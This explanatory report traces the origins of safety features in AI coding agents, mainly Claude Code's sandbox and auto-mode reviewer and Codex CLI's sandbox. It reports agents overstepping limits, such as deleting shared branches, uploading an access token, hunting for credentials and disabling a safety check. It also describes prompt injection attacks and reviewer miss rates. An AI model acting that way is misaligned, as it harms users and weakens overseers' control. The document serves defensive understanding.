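# Where safety features in AI developer tools come from

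## What the safety features are and how their origins can be traced

An agent tool is software that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands for a developer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor are among the best known. These tools usually run on the developer's machine with the developer's access to files, passwords and company servers, so a mistake by the model can delete work or leak secrets before anyone has reviewed what it did. Vendors have added several features to guard against this. The reason for each one is often hard to establish, because companies are much more likely to announce a feature than to explain why they built it.

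### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and copies usually exist both on the developer's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The model lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. But the instruction was vague, and the developer may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident at the company, one of several from its internal log of such episodes.

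Claude Code runs read-only actions, such as listing branches, without a prompt. Before deleting a branch, it first checks its rules. An allowlist is a list of commands, tools or sites that the model may use without a prompt. Its weakness is that a rule matches the text of a command, regardless of what the command does. For example, a variant of the command that uploads ordinary work deletes a branch on a server, so a developer who has allowed every form of that command has also allowed the deletion. Even vendors misjudge how much a rule covers. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, in April 2026 the company stopped rules for a file-search command from also approving the forms of it that delete files.

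If no rule decides whether an action is allowed, the tool can show a permission prompt, which asks the user before the action runs. Here the developer sees the delete command and can refuse it, but the command doesn't show which branches colleagues still need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) treats this as the problem that agents add to older permission screens: the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. A command's direct effects can also be unclear. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file damage by agents, counts 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

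In automatic review, a second model call decides whether the action may run. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Codex has one too, but by default it sends approval questions to the user. Anthropic's reviewing model would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. Anthropic tells users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In a test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewing model let 17% through, mostly because it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

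A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, without judging the command itself. The limits are enforced outside the model, usually by the operating system. Anthropic routes a sandboxed command's traffic through a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each address against a list. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox defines the technical boundaries, while the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. The sandbox may not help in the branch example. If the developer has already allowed the code server's address for everyday work, the sandbox lets the deletion request through and the server carries it out.

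Sandboxes also have gaps. According to Anthropic's sandbox guide, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the tool's own file-editing functions or any external tool servers the user has connected. Anthropic warns elsewhere that data the agent can read may still leak through any isolation that permits some network traffic, and an agent that can write to the project can still damage it.

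Two further features let people other than the vendor shape these checks. A hook is a script, supplied by a user or organisation, that the tool runs at a fixed point, such as before each command. It could block every deletion on the shared server, but it catches only what its author thought of. Managed settings are configuration that an organisation's administrators set and individual users cannot loosen. An administrator could use them to require the sandbox on every developer's machine, but any feature turned on this way still has its own weaknesses.

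### Three kinds of record

An audit log records who did what and when, so that an organisation can inspect it later. It does not prevent any action. In the branch example, the company could use the log to find out whose session deleted the branches and at what time, which would help it repair the damage and decide who is responsible.

People easily confuse audit logs with two other records that agent tools produce. One is the session transcript, a saved copy of the conversation, including the commands, which developers normally use to pick up where they left off. Claude Code writes its transcripts to files in the developer's home folder. The automatic reviewer blocks the agent from writing to those files, but the developer can edit or delete them, so they are poor evidence against the developer. Transcripts can also be incomplete. In spring 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that cut long conversations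 short when someone reopened them, and another that hid failures to save, such as when the disk was full.

Telemetry is data about usage and errors that a tool sends to its vendor or to an organisation's own monitoring system to show how the software performs. Claude Code can export this data in the widely used OpenTelemetry format, but it leaves out the details of what each tool call contained unless an organisation switches them on. To have the basis for an audit log rather than just usage statistics, a company would need to collect those details, tie them to named employees and store them where those employees can't alter them.

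### Approval fatigue and prompt injection

Vendors repeatedly cite two problems when they explain these features. The first is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them when there are many. This problem is older than AI agents. Research reviewed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* found that few users read or understood the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that people accept consent dialogs without scrutiny when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, said they grew less careful with agent tools over time, clicked through prompts they recognised, and sometimes skipped the review under deadline pressure.

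A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that users trust the tool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, surely in part because most commands are harmless. But some users stop answering prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, the tool had approval to act without asking, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes to users otherwise facing hundreds of prompts in a session. More prompts can thus lead to less review. Anthropic and OpenAI both make this argument for sandboxes, which let the tool run routine commands within a fixed boundary without asking.

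Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one body of text. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) regard this mixing as unavoidable in agents. A permission prompt helps only if the user notices that the proposed command follows someone else's instructions. Anthropic's automatic review withholds tool results from the reviewing model so that hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly.

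A sandbox limits the damage a fooled model can do. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys it finds on the machine, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change system files to regain network access.

### Six possible origins

A safety feature can begin with a user request, an accident, a vulnerability report, the vendor's own design, corporate purchasing, or copying from another tool.

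The simplest origin is a user request, in which someone asks for the feature, usually in a public issue tracker, and the vendor builds it. Other features are a vendor's response to an accident, in which an agent did real damage or nearly did. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic's internal log has other examples, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster. The third origin is a vulnerability report, in which a researcher or user shows that somebody could get past a safeguard, and the vendor repairs it, whether or not any harm has occurred.

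Some safety features come from the vendor's own engineers, who foresee a danger and build something to address it. Claude Code's original rule that every file change and shell command needed approval appears to be one of these. Anthropic calls the rule "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Other features come from corporate purchasing, when a company makes a feature a condition of buying or renewing. Vendors also copy each other. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agent tools and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word. Copying explains how a feature reached the second tool, but not why the first tool had it.

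One feature often has several of these origins. Anthropic's account of auto mode begins with users who had tired of clicking "approve", then turns to accidents in the company's own log. It also explains design choices that probably nobody outside the company asked for, such as hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't use them to win approval. It is therefore more useful to identify what each origin contributed than to look for a single one. The fatigue explains why Anthropic wanted fewer prompts, and the accidents explain what the reviewer looks for.

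A feature and its default setting also have different origins. Auto mode started as an optional preview. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans, giving the new reason that automatic review had done at least as well as human approval in months of tests. Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer so that administrators could review the change, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. The pressures behind a default therefore vary by customer. Defaults also differ between vendors. Codex applies its sandbox by default, with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, while Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Most people never change a default, so the choice of default matters more for them than the decision to build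 the feature.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about origins rest on evidence of very uneven quality, and it helps to grade it.

The strongest grade of evidence is a stated reason, where the vendor says publicly why it built the feature. Anthropic's article on auto mode is a good example because it describes the problem, gives examples from the log and connects them to particular rules. Stated reasons still deserve some suspicion because the vendor chooses which ones to publish, and users' fatigue with prompts makes a better public explanation than a large customer's threat to leave.

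A linked record is a release note, code change or advisory that points to a particular request or incident. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reproduces one for the open-source component on which Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox. The component failed to enforce its network limits under one configuration. The advisory names the version with the repair, 0.0.16, and thanks the person who reported the flaw, so what prompted the repair is documented. Such a record accounts for one change but gives little evidence of why the vendor wanted a sandbox in the first place.

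The weakest grade is timing alone, where the feature followed an event and nothing else connects them. Timing is very weak evidence for agent tools because vendors release updates so often. Anthropic's changelog lists ten versions of Claude Code between 10 and 18 April 2026, some with dozens of changes. Some safety-related change will have followed within days of any accident that made the news that spring.

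### A setting for companies that may not have asked

A setting in Claude Code shows how the grades work in practice. The sandbox depends on other programs, which some machines lack. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox. Until March 2026 it did so without warning, even for users who had turned the sandbox on. On 17 March Anthropic added a visible warning at startup and listed the change as a security fix. Eight days later it added `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, a setting that makes the tool exit with an error when the sandbox can't start.

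The changelog entry describes what the setting does but gives no reason for it. In the sandbox guide, Anthropic wrote that the setting was "intended for managed deployments that require sandboxing as a security gate". A managed deployment is an installation that a company's administrators control. This identifies the intended buyer but does not show who had the idea. It may have come from a customer, from whoever noticed the silent failure, or from an Anthropic engineer who realised, a week after adding the warning, that a warning is useless on a machine where nobody is watching the screen. Anthropic has since softened the wording in a newer version of the guide, which says only that such deployments "can use this setting".

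Only timing supports the link to the earlier fix, though it is more suggestive than most such links because both changes deal with the same failure. The link to corporate purchasing is a guess based on the intended audience. The release note has no issue number, which would have made the first link a linked record, and there is no statement such as "customers told us they needed this", which would have made the second a stated reason. Anthropic has also not explained why Claude Code still continues without the sandbox by default.

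### What the public record leaves out

How much anyone can learn about a safety feature's origins depends heavily on whether the tool is open source. Codex CLI is open source, and entries in OpenAI's *Codex changelog* include the numbers of the related code changes, so readers can look up the changes and the discussion around them. Some changes can be traced to a user's complaint. For example, after OpenAI began shipping its own copy of the Linux sandbox program in version 0.115.0, the sandbox failed on some Ubuntu machines. The engineer who fixed it cited a user's report and one commenter's diagnosis in the description of the change.

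Claude Code is closed source, so outsiders have only the changelog, the documentation, a public issue tracker and whatever else Anthropic chooses to publish. Vulnerability reports don't go through the tracker, because Anthropic takes them through a form run by HackerOne, a company that manages vulnerability reporting programmes. The source code became visible only by accident, on 31 March 2026, when a routine update exposed nearly 2,000 files, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Barbaste and colleagues had to rely on a circulated snapshot of the code for their comparison. A snapshot shows how a feature works at one moment, but mostly doesn't show who wanted it. Michael and Roesner faced a similar limit with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, because they could test how permissions behaved but couldn't examine the internal rules.

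Good documentation makes up for some of this when a vendor writes it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has complained that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which leaves him unsure how far to trust them. He said this while praising Anthropic for publishing a detailed account of its own.

The public record of a tool's development can end when a company replaces the tool. Google launched Gemini CLI as open source and, in *Gemini CLI*, invited developers to inspect the code and verify its security. In May 2026 Google (2026) announced that it was moving users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, while companies with the relevant licences and holders of paid keys kept access to the old tool. The newsletter inspiredbytech (2026) reported that the successor's public repository contained a readme file, a changelog and an animated image. Outsiders could trace Gemini CLI's development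 through more than 6,000 accepted code changes, but for Antigravity CLI they have only release notes.

Sales negotiations leave almost no public record for any tool, open or closed. A bank that won't sign until the vendor adds an audit log says so in a meeting or a security questionnaire, and neither side has much reason to publish it. Any count of origins based on public evidence will therefore overcount user requests and vulnerability reports, which leave numbered records, and undercount features built to close a deal. If a large customer did ask Anthropic for the fail-if-unavailable setting, the public evidence would probably be the same as it is now, one line in a changelog and a phrase about managed deployments.

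## How Claude Code moved from permission prompts to a sandbox and automatic review

Claude Code is a good first case because Anthropic has explained at length why it built two of the tool's main safety features, the sandbox and auto mode. In spring 2025, the tool asked users for permission before almost every change. By the end of September 2026, a second model was answering most of those requests by default. Anthropic based its explanations mainly on how users responded to the prompts, and very little on their written requests.

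### Ask about everything, or about nothing

Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on 22 May 2025. It could read files freely but asked before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions only a few exceptions, such as `echo` and `cat`, which print text.

Even before then, users had ways to see fewer prompts. Anthropic's changelog entries dated 2 April 2025 list a keyboard shortcut for accepting all file edits and a command for managing approved tools. Later that month, Anthropic let teams store permission rules in a settings file shared by everyone on a project. In early June, it removed some prompts it considered unnecessary and fixed a bug that had triggered permission prompts for search tools.

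The most drastic option was `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns the prompts off when a developer adds it to the command that starts Claude Code. It existed by 2 June 2025, when Anthropic fixed a bug that sometimes stopped it from working in non-interactive runs. Anthropic warns that skipping permissions can be destructive and tells developers to do it only in isolated environments. The current version still won't automatically run a few commands in this mode, such as one that would delete the user's home directory.

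A developer tired of prompts could therefore write allowlist rules, which take some care and are easy to make too broad, or add one command-line option that turned off the prompts and nearly all the protection that came with them.

### How the sandbox works

Anthropic released the sandbox as a research preview in October 2025. The company wanted to reduce the approval fatigue and lost time that constant permission prompts cause, and to limit the danger of prompt injection in an agent with broad access to a machine.

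The developer turns on the sandbox by typing `/sandbox` and then chooses between two modes. In one, sandboxed commands run without a prompt. In the other, Claude Code still asks for permission, and the sandbox's limits also apply.

When the model proposes a command, Claude Code runs it under restrictions that the operating system enforces. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source program that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. Any program that the command starts inherits the same restrictions, so they cover everything the setup script in the earlier example does.

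According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, a sandboxed command can by default change files only in the project folder and its subfolders, but it can read almost the whole computer. Reading is probably allowed so widely because compilers and similar programs need files from all over the machine. Developers can block access to particular folders.

A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through the proxy, the relay program described earlier. According to Anthropic's launch documentation, if a command requests a domain that isn't yet on the proxy's list, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow the connection once, or add the domain to the list permanently.

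These defaults show why Anthropic insists on both file and network limits. A command that can read most of the disk can usually read private keys, so only the network limits stop it from sending them elsewhere. In 2026, Anthropic let developers switch off the file limits and keep the network ones. It warns that a command could then alter files that later commands run or read, including Claude Code's own settings, and so give itself wider access the next time.

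By default, the proxy allows or blocks traffic by site name and doesn't decrypt it, so it can't distinguish an ordinary upload from a stolen file. Approving a broad domain such as github.com can therefore let private data out. In August 2026 Anthropic added an option that keeps real passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, so that an agent that has been tricked can't leak them. On Linux, a sandboxed command can receive a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value as the request leaves the machine. On a Mac, the same setting blocks access to the file that holds the password or key.

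Anthropic applied a stricter version of this idea to Claude Code on the web, which it launched alongside the sandbox. The agent runs on a remote machine, and the credentials for the code server stay outside the sandbox. A proxy inspects each request to that server before attaching the real credentials. It checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session. This would probably have stopped the deletion of shared branches described earlier, whereas a list of allowed addresses could not have.

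### Fewer prompts, but more upkeep

Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The drop is large, but it is weak evidence about other users. Anthropic published no sample size or period with the figure. Its engineers can get help configuring the sandbox from the colleagues who built it, so they may benefit more than outside developers would. The reduction also depends on the chosen mode, since a developer who keeps the regular prompts gets little or no reduction. The figure measures only interruptions, and although Anthropic wrote that the sandbox reduces prompts "safely", it did not report how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or let through.

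Some ordinary work can't be done inside the sandbox. For example, Docker, a widely used program for running software in containers, is incompatible with it. Anthropic therefore lets the model retry a command outside the sandbox if the sandbox caused it to fail, after the usual permission check. In April 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that had let these retries run without a prompt. Developers can turn the retry off.

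By March 2026 Anthropic described the sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance". Each new capability had to be configured, and anything that needed the network or the host machine broke the isolation. Skipping permission prompts took no maintenance but gave no protection. Anthropic presented auto mode as a way to let Claude Code run unattended for long periods without either the maintenance or the lack of protection.

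### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026). It began as a research preview for Team plan customers. In mid-April Anthropic extended it to Max plan subscribers and removed the start-up option that users had needed to enable it.

In the version that Anthropic described at launch, each action falls into one of three tiers:

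1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So does anything that matches the user's own allow rules. Claude Code sets aside rules broad enough to let a command run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic's reason is that developers can inspect these edits through version control, the system that records successive versions of a project.
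3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model. This includes most shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The reviewing model works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage, which keeps the check fast and inexpensive. If the verdict is to block, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked. According to Anthropic's launch documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reviewing even when the developer was working with a different model.

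The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so it lacks some relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic tried other arrangements before choosing this one. The reviewing model did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only the actions, it let the fewest dangerous ones through but also blocked things the user had plainly requested. The final design includes the user's messages so that the reviewer can check actions against what the user asked for. Anthropic has since added the project's standing instructions to the reviewer's input, which developers keep in a file called CLAUDE.md.

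The reviewing model's instructions define consent narrowly. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order to fix it, and anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. At launch the reviewer also had more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, turning off logs, searching for usable passwords and pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. By default it trusted only the repository the user was working in, but users could add other servers and services.

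Claude Code hides tool results from the reviewing model, but the main agent still reads them, so prompt injection needs a separate defence. A scanner checks each tool result before the agent reads it and attaches a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the scanner and then steer the agent into an action that the reviewing model accepts as something the user wanted.

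Claude Code adds further checks when the main agent hands part of a task to a second agent. The second agent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, so anything it does to follow that instruction looks authorised. The reviewing model therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with what the human asked for. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, in case something the agent read while working took control of it.

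When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The user doesn't have to do anything unless there are three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, at which point Claude Code goes back to permission prompts.

In a run with no user present, the original version stopped the whole process at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This suits long unattended jobs, but it removes a limit on how many times an agent can try to get around a block.

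### What the launch tests found

Anthropic tested the reviewing model on three sets of actions. It used the largest, 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, to measure how often the model blocks harmless work. The smallest was the set of 52 real cases of overstepping mentioned earlier. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send private data out of the machine, many of them disguised.

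| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (about 9) |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% (about 18) | 5.7% (about 57) |

The second stage avoids wrongly blocking about 810 harmless calls, but it lets through roughly five more of the real dangerous actions and 39 more of the artificial leaks. Anthropic accepted that trade-off because a tool that blocks one harmless call in twelve would be very annoying to use. With the second stage, the tool blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, or one in 250, and a wrong block usually leads only to a retry.

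The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model interpreted a real instruction or an earlier approval as covering more than it did. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The reviewing model identified such an action as dangerous but treated the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

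With a 17% miss rate, auto mode catches about five dangerous actions in six, which is a big improvement for a developer who had been skipping all permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

### The case for making it the default

A default also applies to people who read their prompts, so it needed a comparison with human reviewers. Anthropic published that comparison in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

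The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed. Both allowed 110.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer on a live system. The 13.6% figure therefore probably underestimates how often real users catch a dangerous command. The study's setting less easily explains the change over time. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Anthropic had previously inferred mostly from high approval rates.

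Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for and found serious harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Some people may well keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

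Outside testing led Anthropic to change the product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewing model more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had held back. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The origin of this change is clear because Anthropic names the tester, the weakness and the fix.

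The prompt injection tests provide little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because the newest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against these models in auto mode. With every safeguard switched off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, less than one attempt in a thousand.

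### Where both features stand in late 2026

The default changed on individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 28 September, Anthropic extended the change to interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan and cloud provider, unless the user or an administrator had chosen something else. The health-privacy exception still applies. Claude Code's previous default is now an option called Manual mode.

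On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for non-interactive sessions (those with nobody at the keyboard) on outside cloud providers. It reversed this on 16 October, so these sessions again start in Manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance. The changelog gives no reason for either decision.

The sandbox is still optional, and none of the many sandbox changes in the changelog up to 10 November turns it on for everyone. Anthropic doesn't explain in the changelog why auto mode became the default when the older sandbox didn't. Much of the reason is probably practical, since the sandbox needs extra software on Linux, doesn't run on native Windows, and can break ordinary commands, whereas auto mode needs little setup. Most users therefore now rely on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, and have no boundary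 enforced by the operating system unless they turn on the sandbox.

The two features now work more closely together. Since 14 September, an agent in auto mode can list the internet addresses a sandboxed command needs. The reviewing model evaluates the command and the addresses together, and if it approves them, the sandbox opens those addresses for that command only. Under the original system, a user could approve an address once and leave it open for every later command.

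In October 2025, the sandbox's appeal was that commands inside it could run without individual approval. They still run without a prompt, but since 23 September they have had to wait for the automatic review when it runs on Anthropic's own servers, as have read-only commands.

By default, Claude Code keeps running if the sandbox can't start. But if Anthropic's server is reviewing a session and returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks that action.

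### User behaviour, incidents or Anthropic's own plans

Anthropic's stated reason for both features is approval fatigue. When it introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't establish fatigue, because users who refuse 7% of prompts are still reviewing some of them. The August announcement included more telling figures, with users rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. They were evidently willing to disagree with Claude when they had something substantial to read.

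The other behaviour Anthropic cites is avoiding permission prompts. In its August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. These figures support the August decision to change the default, but they can't show how common avoidance was before March, because auto mode had been available for months by August. The launch article named the skip option as one of two ways users avoided fatigue, but gave no figure for its use.

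None of this is a user request in the usual sense. The sandbox announcement and the auto mode articles don't cite an entry in the issue tracker or credit a user with the idea. Anthropic sometimes gives such credit. When it released hooks in June 2025, it thanked the community in the changelog and linked to the issue where users had discussed them. Users may still have asked for a sandbox or a safer way to skip prompts, but the evidence of demand that Anthropic cites is how people responded to the prompts, which it could measure without anyone filing a request.

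Incidents influenced Claude Code's design in a different way. Besides the deleted branches and the uploaded access token, Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that tried to migrate a production database, which means changing the structure of a database that live services use. Another agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Others tried to put a private script on a public code-sharing site, or retried a failed release with the safety check turned off.

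Several of these incidents closely match the reviewing model's rules, such as those against searching for credentials and skipping safeguards on shared systems. Anthropic also wrote that it tuned the reviewer to focus on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of both. This is good evidence that the incidents shaped the rules. But the log is private and the published examples have no dates, so nobody outside Anthropic can check which incident came before which rule.

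The incidents alone would have been a reason to ask the user for permission more often. Automatic review looks like the safer choice only when the evidence about fatigue is also considered. Incidents played an even smaller part in the public case for the sandbox. Anthropic's announcement describes what an attacker could do through prompt injection but mentions no case in which an attacker had done it.

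Anthropic also had commercial reasons to reduce prompts. When it introduced auto mode, it noted that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away. In August it reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans completed about 25% more sets of code changes, and that the mode made it more practical to leave its newest models running for hours. A company that sells models for long unattended work needs an alternative to prompting users every few minutes, whether or not they are tired of answering. Later that month, Anthropic added a button to its permission prompts that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, so any later growth in use partly reflects Anthropic's promotion.

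The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic made these changes on its own initiative. Its main stated reason was user behaviour, and it also drew rules from the incident log. Its engineers chose the sandbox and automatic review in response to habits that the tool had encouraged, since Anthropic had created both the constant prompts and the option to skip them.

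## Why Codex CLI was built around a sandbox

Codex CLI had a sandbox, at least on Macs, when OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025. Anthropic added one to Claude Code about five months after that tool's general release. Because Codex's sandbox shipped with the first version, no accident or vulnerability report in the tool could have prompted it. Codex is therefore a good test of whether vendors sometimes build safety features on their own initiative, and OpenAI apparently did. But the first version protected fewer people than its documentation implied, and outsiders started correcting it within a day.

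### What the first version isolated

At launch, Codex had three modes. In Suggest, the default, it could read files but was supposed to ask before every edit and every other command. Auto Edit let it change files without asking. Full Auto also let it run commands without asking, but with the network off and changes confined to its starting folder and temporary files. In the README, the code's introductory document, OpenAI gave "defense-in-depth" as the reason for these limits. Codex also warned users who started either of the freer modes in a folder that Git wasn't tracking, since they would have had no easy way to undo its changes.

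On a Mac, Codex enforced the limits with Seatbelt, the macOS framework that Claude Code later adopted. Commands could write only to a short list of folders, and the network block also covered any program a command started.

Codex did not enforce a sandbox on Linux. In the original README, OpenAI recommended running it inside a Docker container there, but described the Mac and Linux arrangements together as "transparent" to everyday use, so a Linux user could easily have concluded that Codex set up the container itself. The built-in instructions to the model also mentioned a "sandboxed, git-backed workspace". Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, searched the code for that sandbox on launch day and found one only for macOS.

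The next morning OpenAI (2025) merged a correction from Christopher Cooper, apparently an outside contributor, who had noticed that Codex had no sandboxing on Linux. The new README disclosed this. An hour earlier OpenAI had merged a fix from another contributor, Brayden Moon, because Codex in Suggest mode had been running commands from a built-in list of "safe" ones without asking, although according to the documentation it would always ask first. Both fixes are linked records, because each code change includes a description of the fault that led to it.

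A third fix that morning, by contrast, let Codex run on Windows without a sandbox. Codex had been crashing there because it couldn't find one, and after the fix it logged a warning and continued. OpenAI took a stricter view of missing protection in 2026.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

At launch, OpenAI advertised the sandbox as making it safe to let Codex work unattended with "full auto-approval." Anthropic's closest equivalent in the first half of 2025 was an option that turned off permission prompts without replacing them with another safeguard.

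The fullest early explanation came in June 2025 from Fouad Matin, who worked on Codex and agent security at OpenAI. In his talk *Safety and security for code-executing agents*, Matin (2025) said his team worried most about prompt injection and data theft. In his example, a developer asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue in which a stranger has written instructions to send the latest code to an outside address. Codex might well comply, because OpenAI trains it to follow instructions closely. OpenAI can train the model to be more suspicious, but Matin argued that a limit outside the model should block the transfer even if the model attempts it.

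He also worried about plain mistakes, such as installing a malicious package, and about approval fatigue. Nobody wants to approve every `ls`, which only lists files, but he thought turning off all the checks was no better.

Matin stated this reason himself, but about seven weeks after the launch, when he had a finished product to explain. The order of events supports him, and OpenAI also kept investing in the sandbox before any serious public incident with Codex. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI announced in *codex-rs* (2025) that it was rewriting the tool in the programming language Rust, partly to use Linux's own security features directly. The main reason for the rewrite, according to heise's German news report *Security and performance*, was that users had to install other software before they could run Codex.

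The best explanation for the sandbox is that OpenAI designed it itself, though Matin said the Mac version drew heavily on Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, which uses Seatbelt to contain web pages. OpenAI is unlikely to have copied the sandbox from a rival. Willison described Codex at launch as OpenAI's version of Claude Code, and its permission prompts may be partly based on Claude Code's, but Claude Code had no sandbox to copy. OpenAI may also have had private accidents with early versions or learned from attacks on other products, but there is no public evidence of either.

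### One command, two controls

The original modes controlled both what a command can reach and when Codex has to ask for approval, which are easier to understand separately. In June 2025 OpenAI redesigned the sandbox settings to resolve an issue in its public tracker (OpenAI, 2026). Users could then choose among three sandbox modes, `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`, the last of which removes the limits. They set the approval policy separately.

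Suppose the model proposes `npm install`, which downloads the packages that a JavaScript project needs. The command has to write to the project folder and reach the internet. Its fate depends on both settings:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens to `npm install` |
|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Codex asks the user, because the command needs the network |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | The network stays off and the download fails |
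| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex asks the user, because the command changes files and needs the network |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | The command runs at once, with no limits |

People tend to misread the second row. A policy of `never` is less reckless than it sounds, because it only stops Codex from asking for approval. The sandbox still blocks the download, and the model has to work without it. The policy is dangerous mainly when combined with full access.

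In the first row, the command runs outside the sandbox if the user approves it, and so do any setup scripts in the packages. But under the same settings, Codex can run the project's tests without asking if they need only the project folder.

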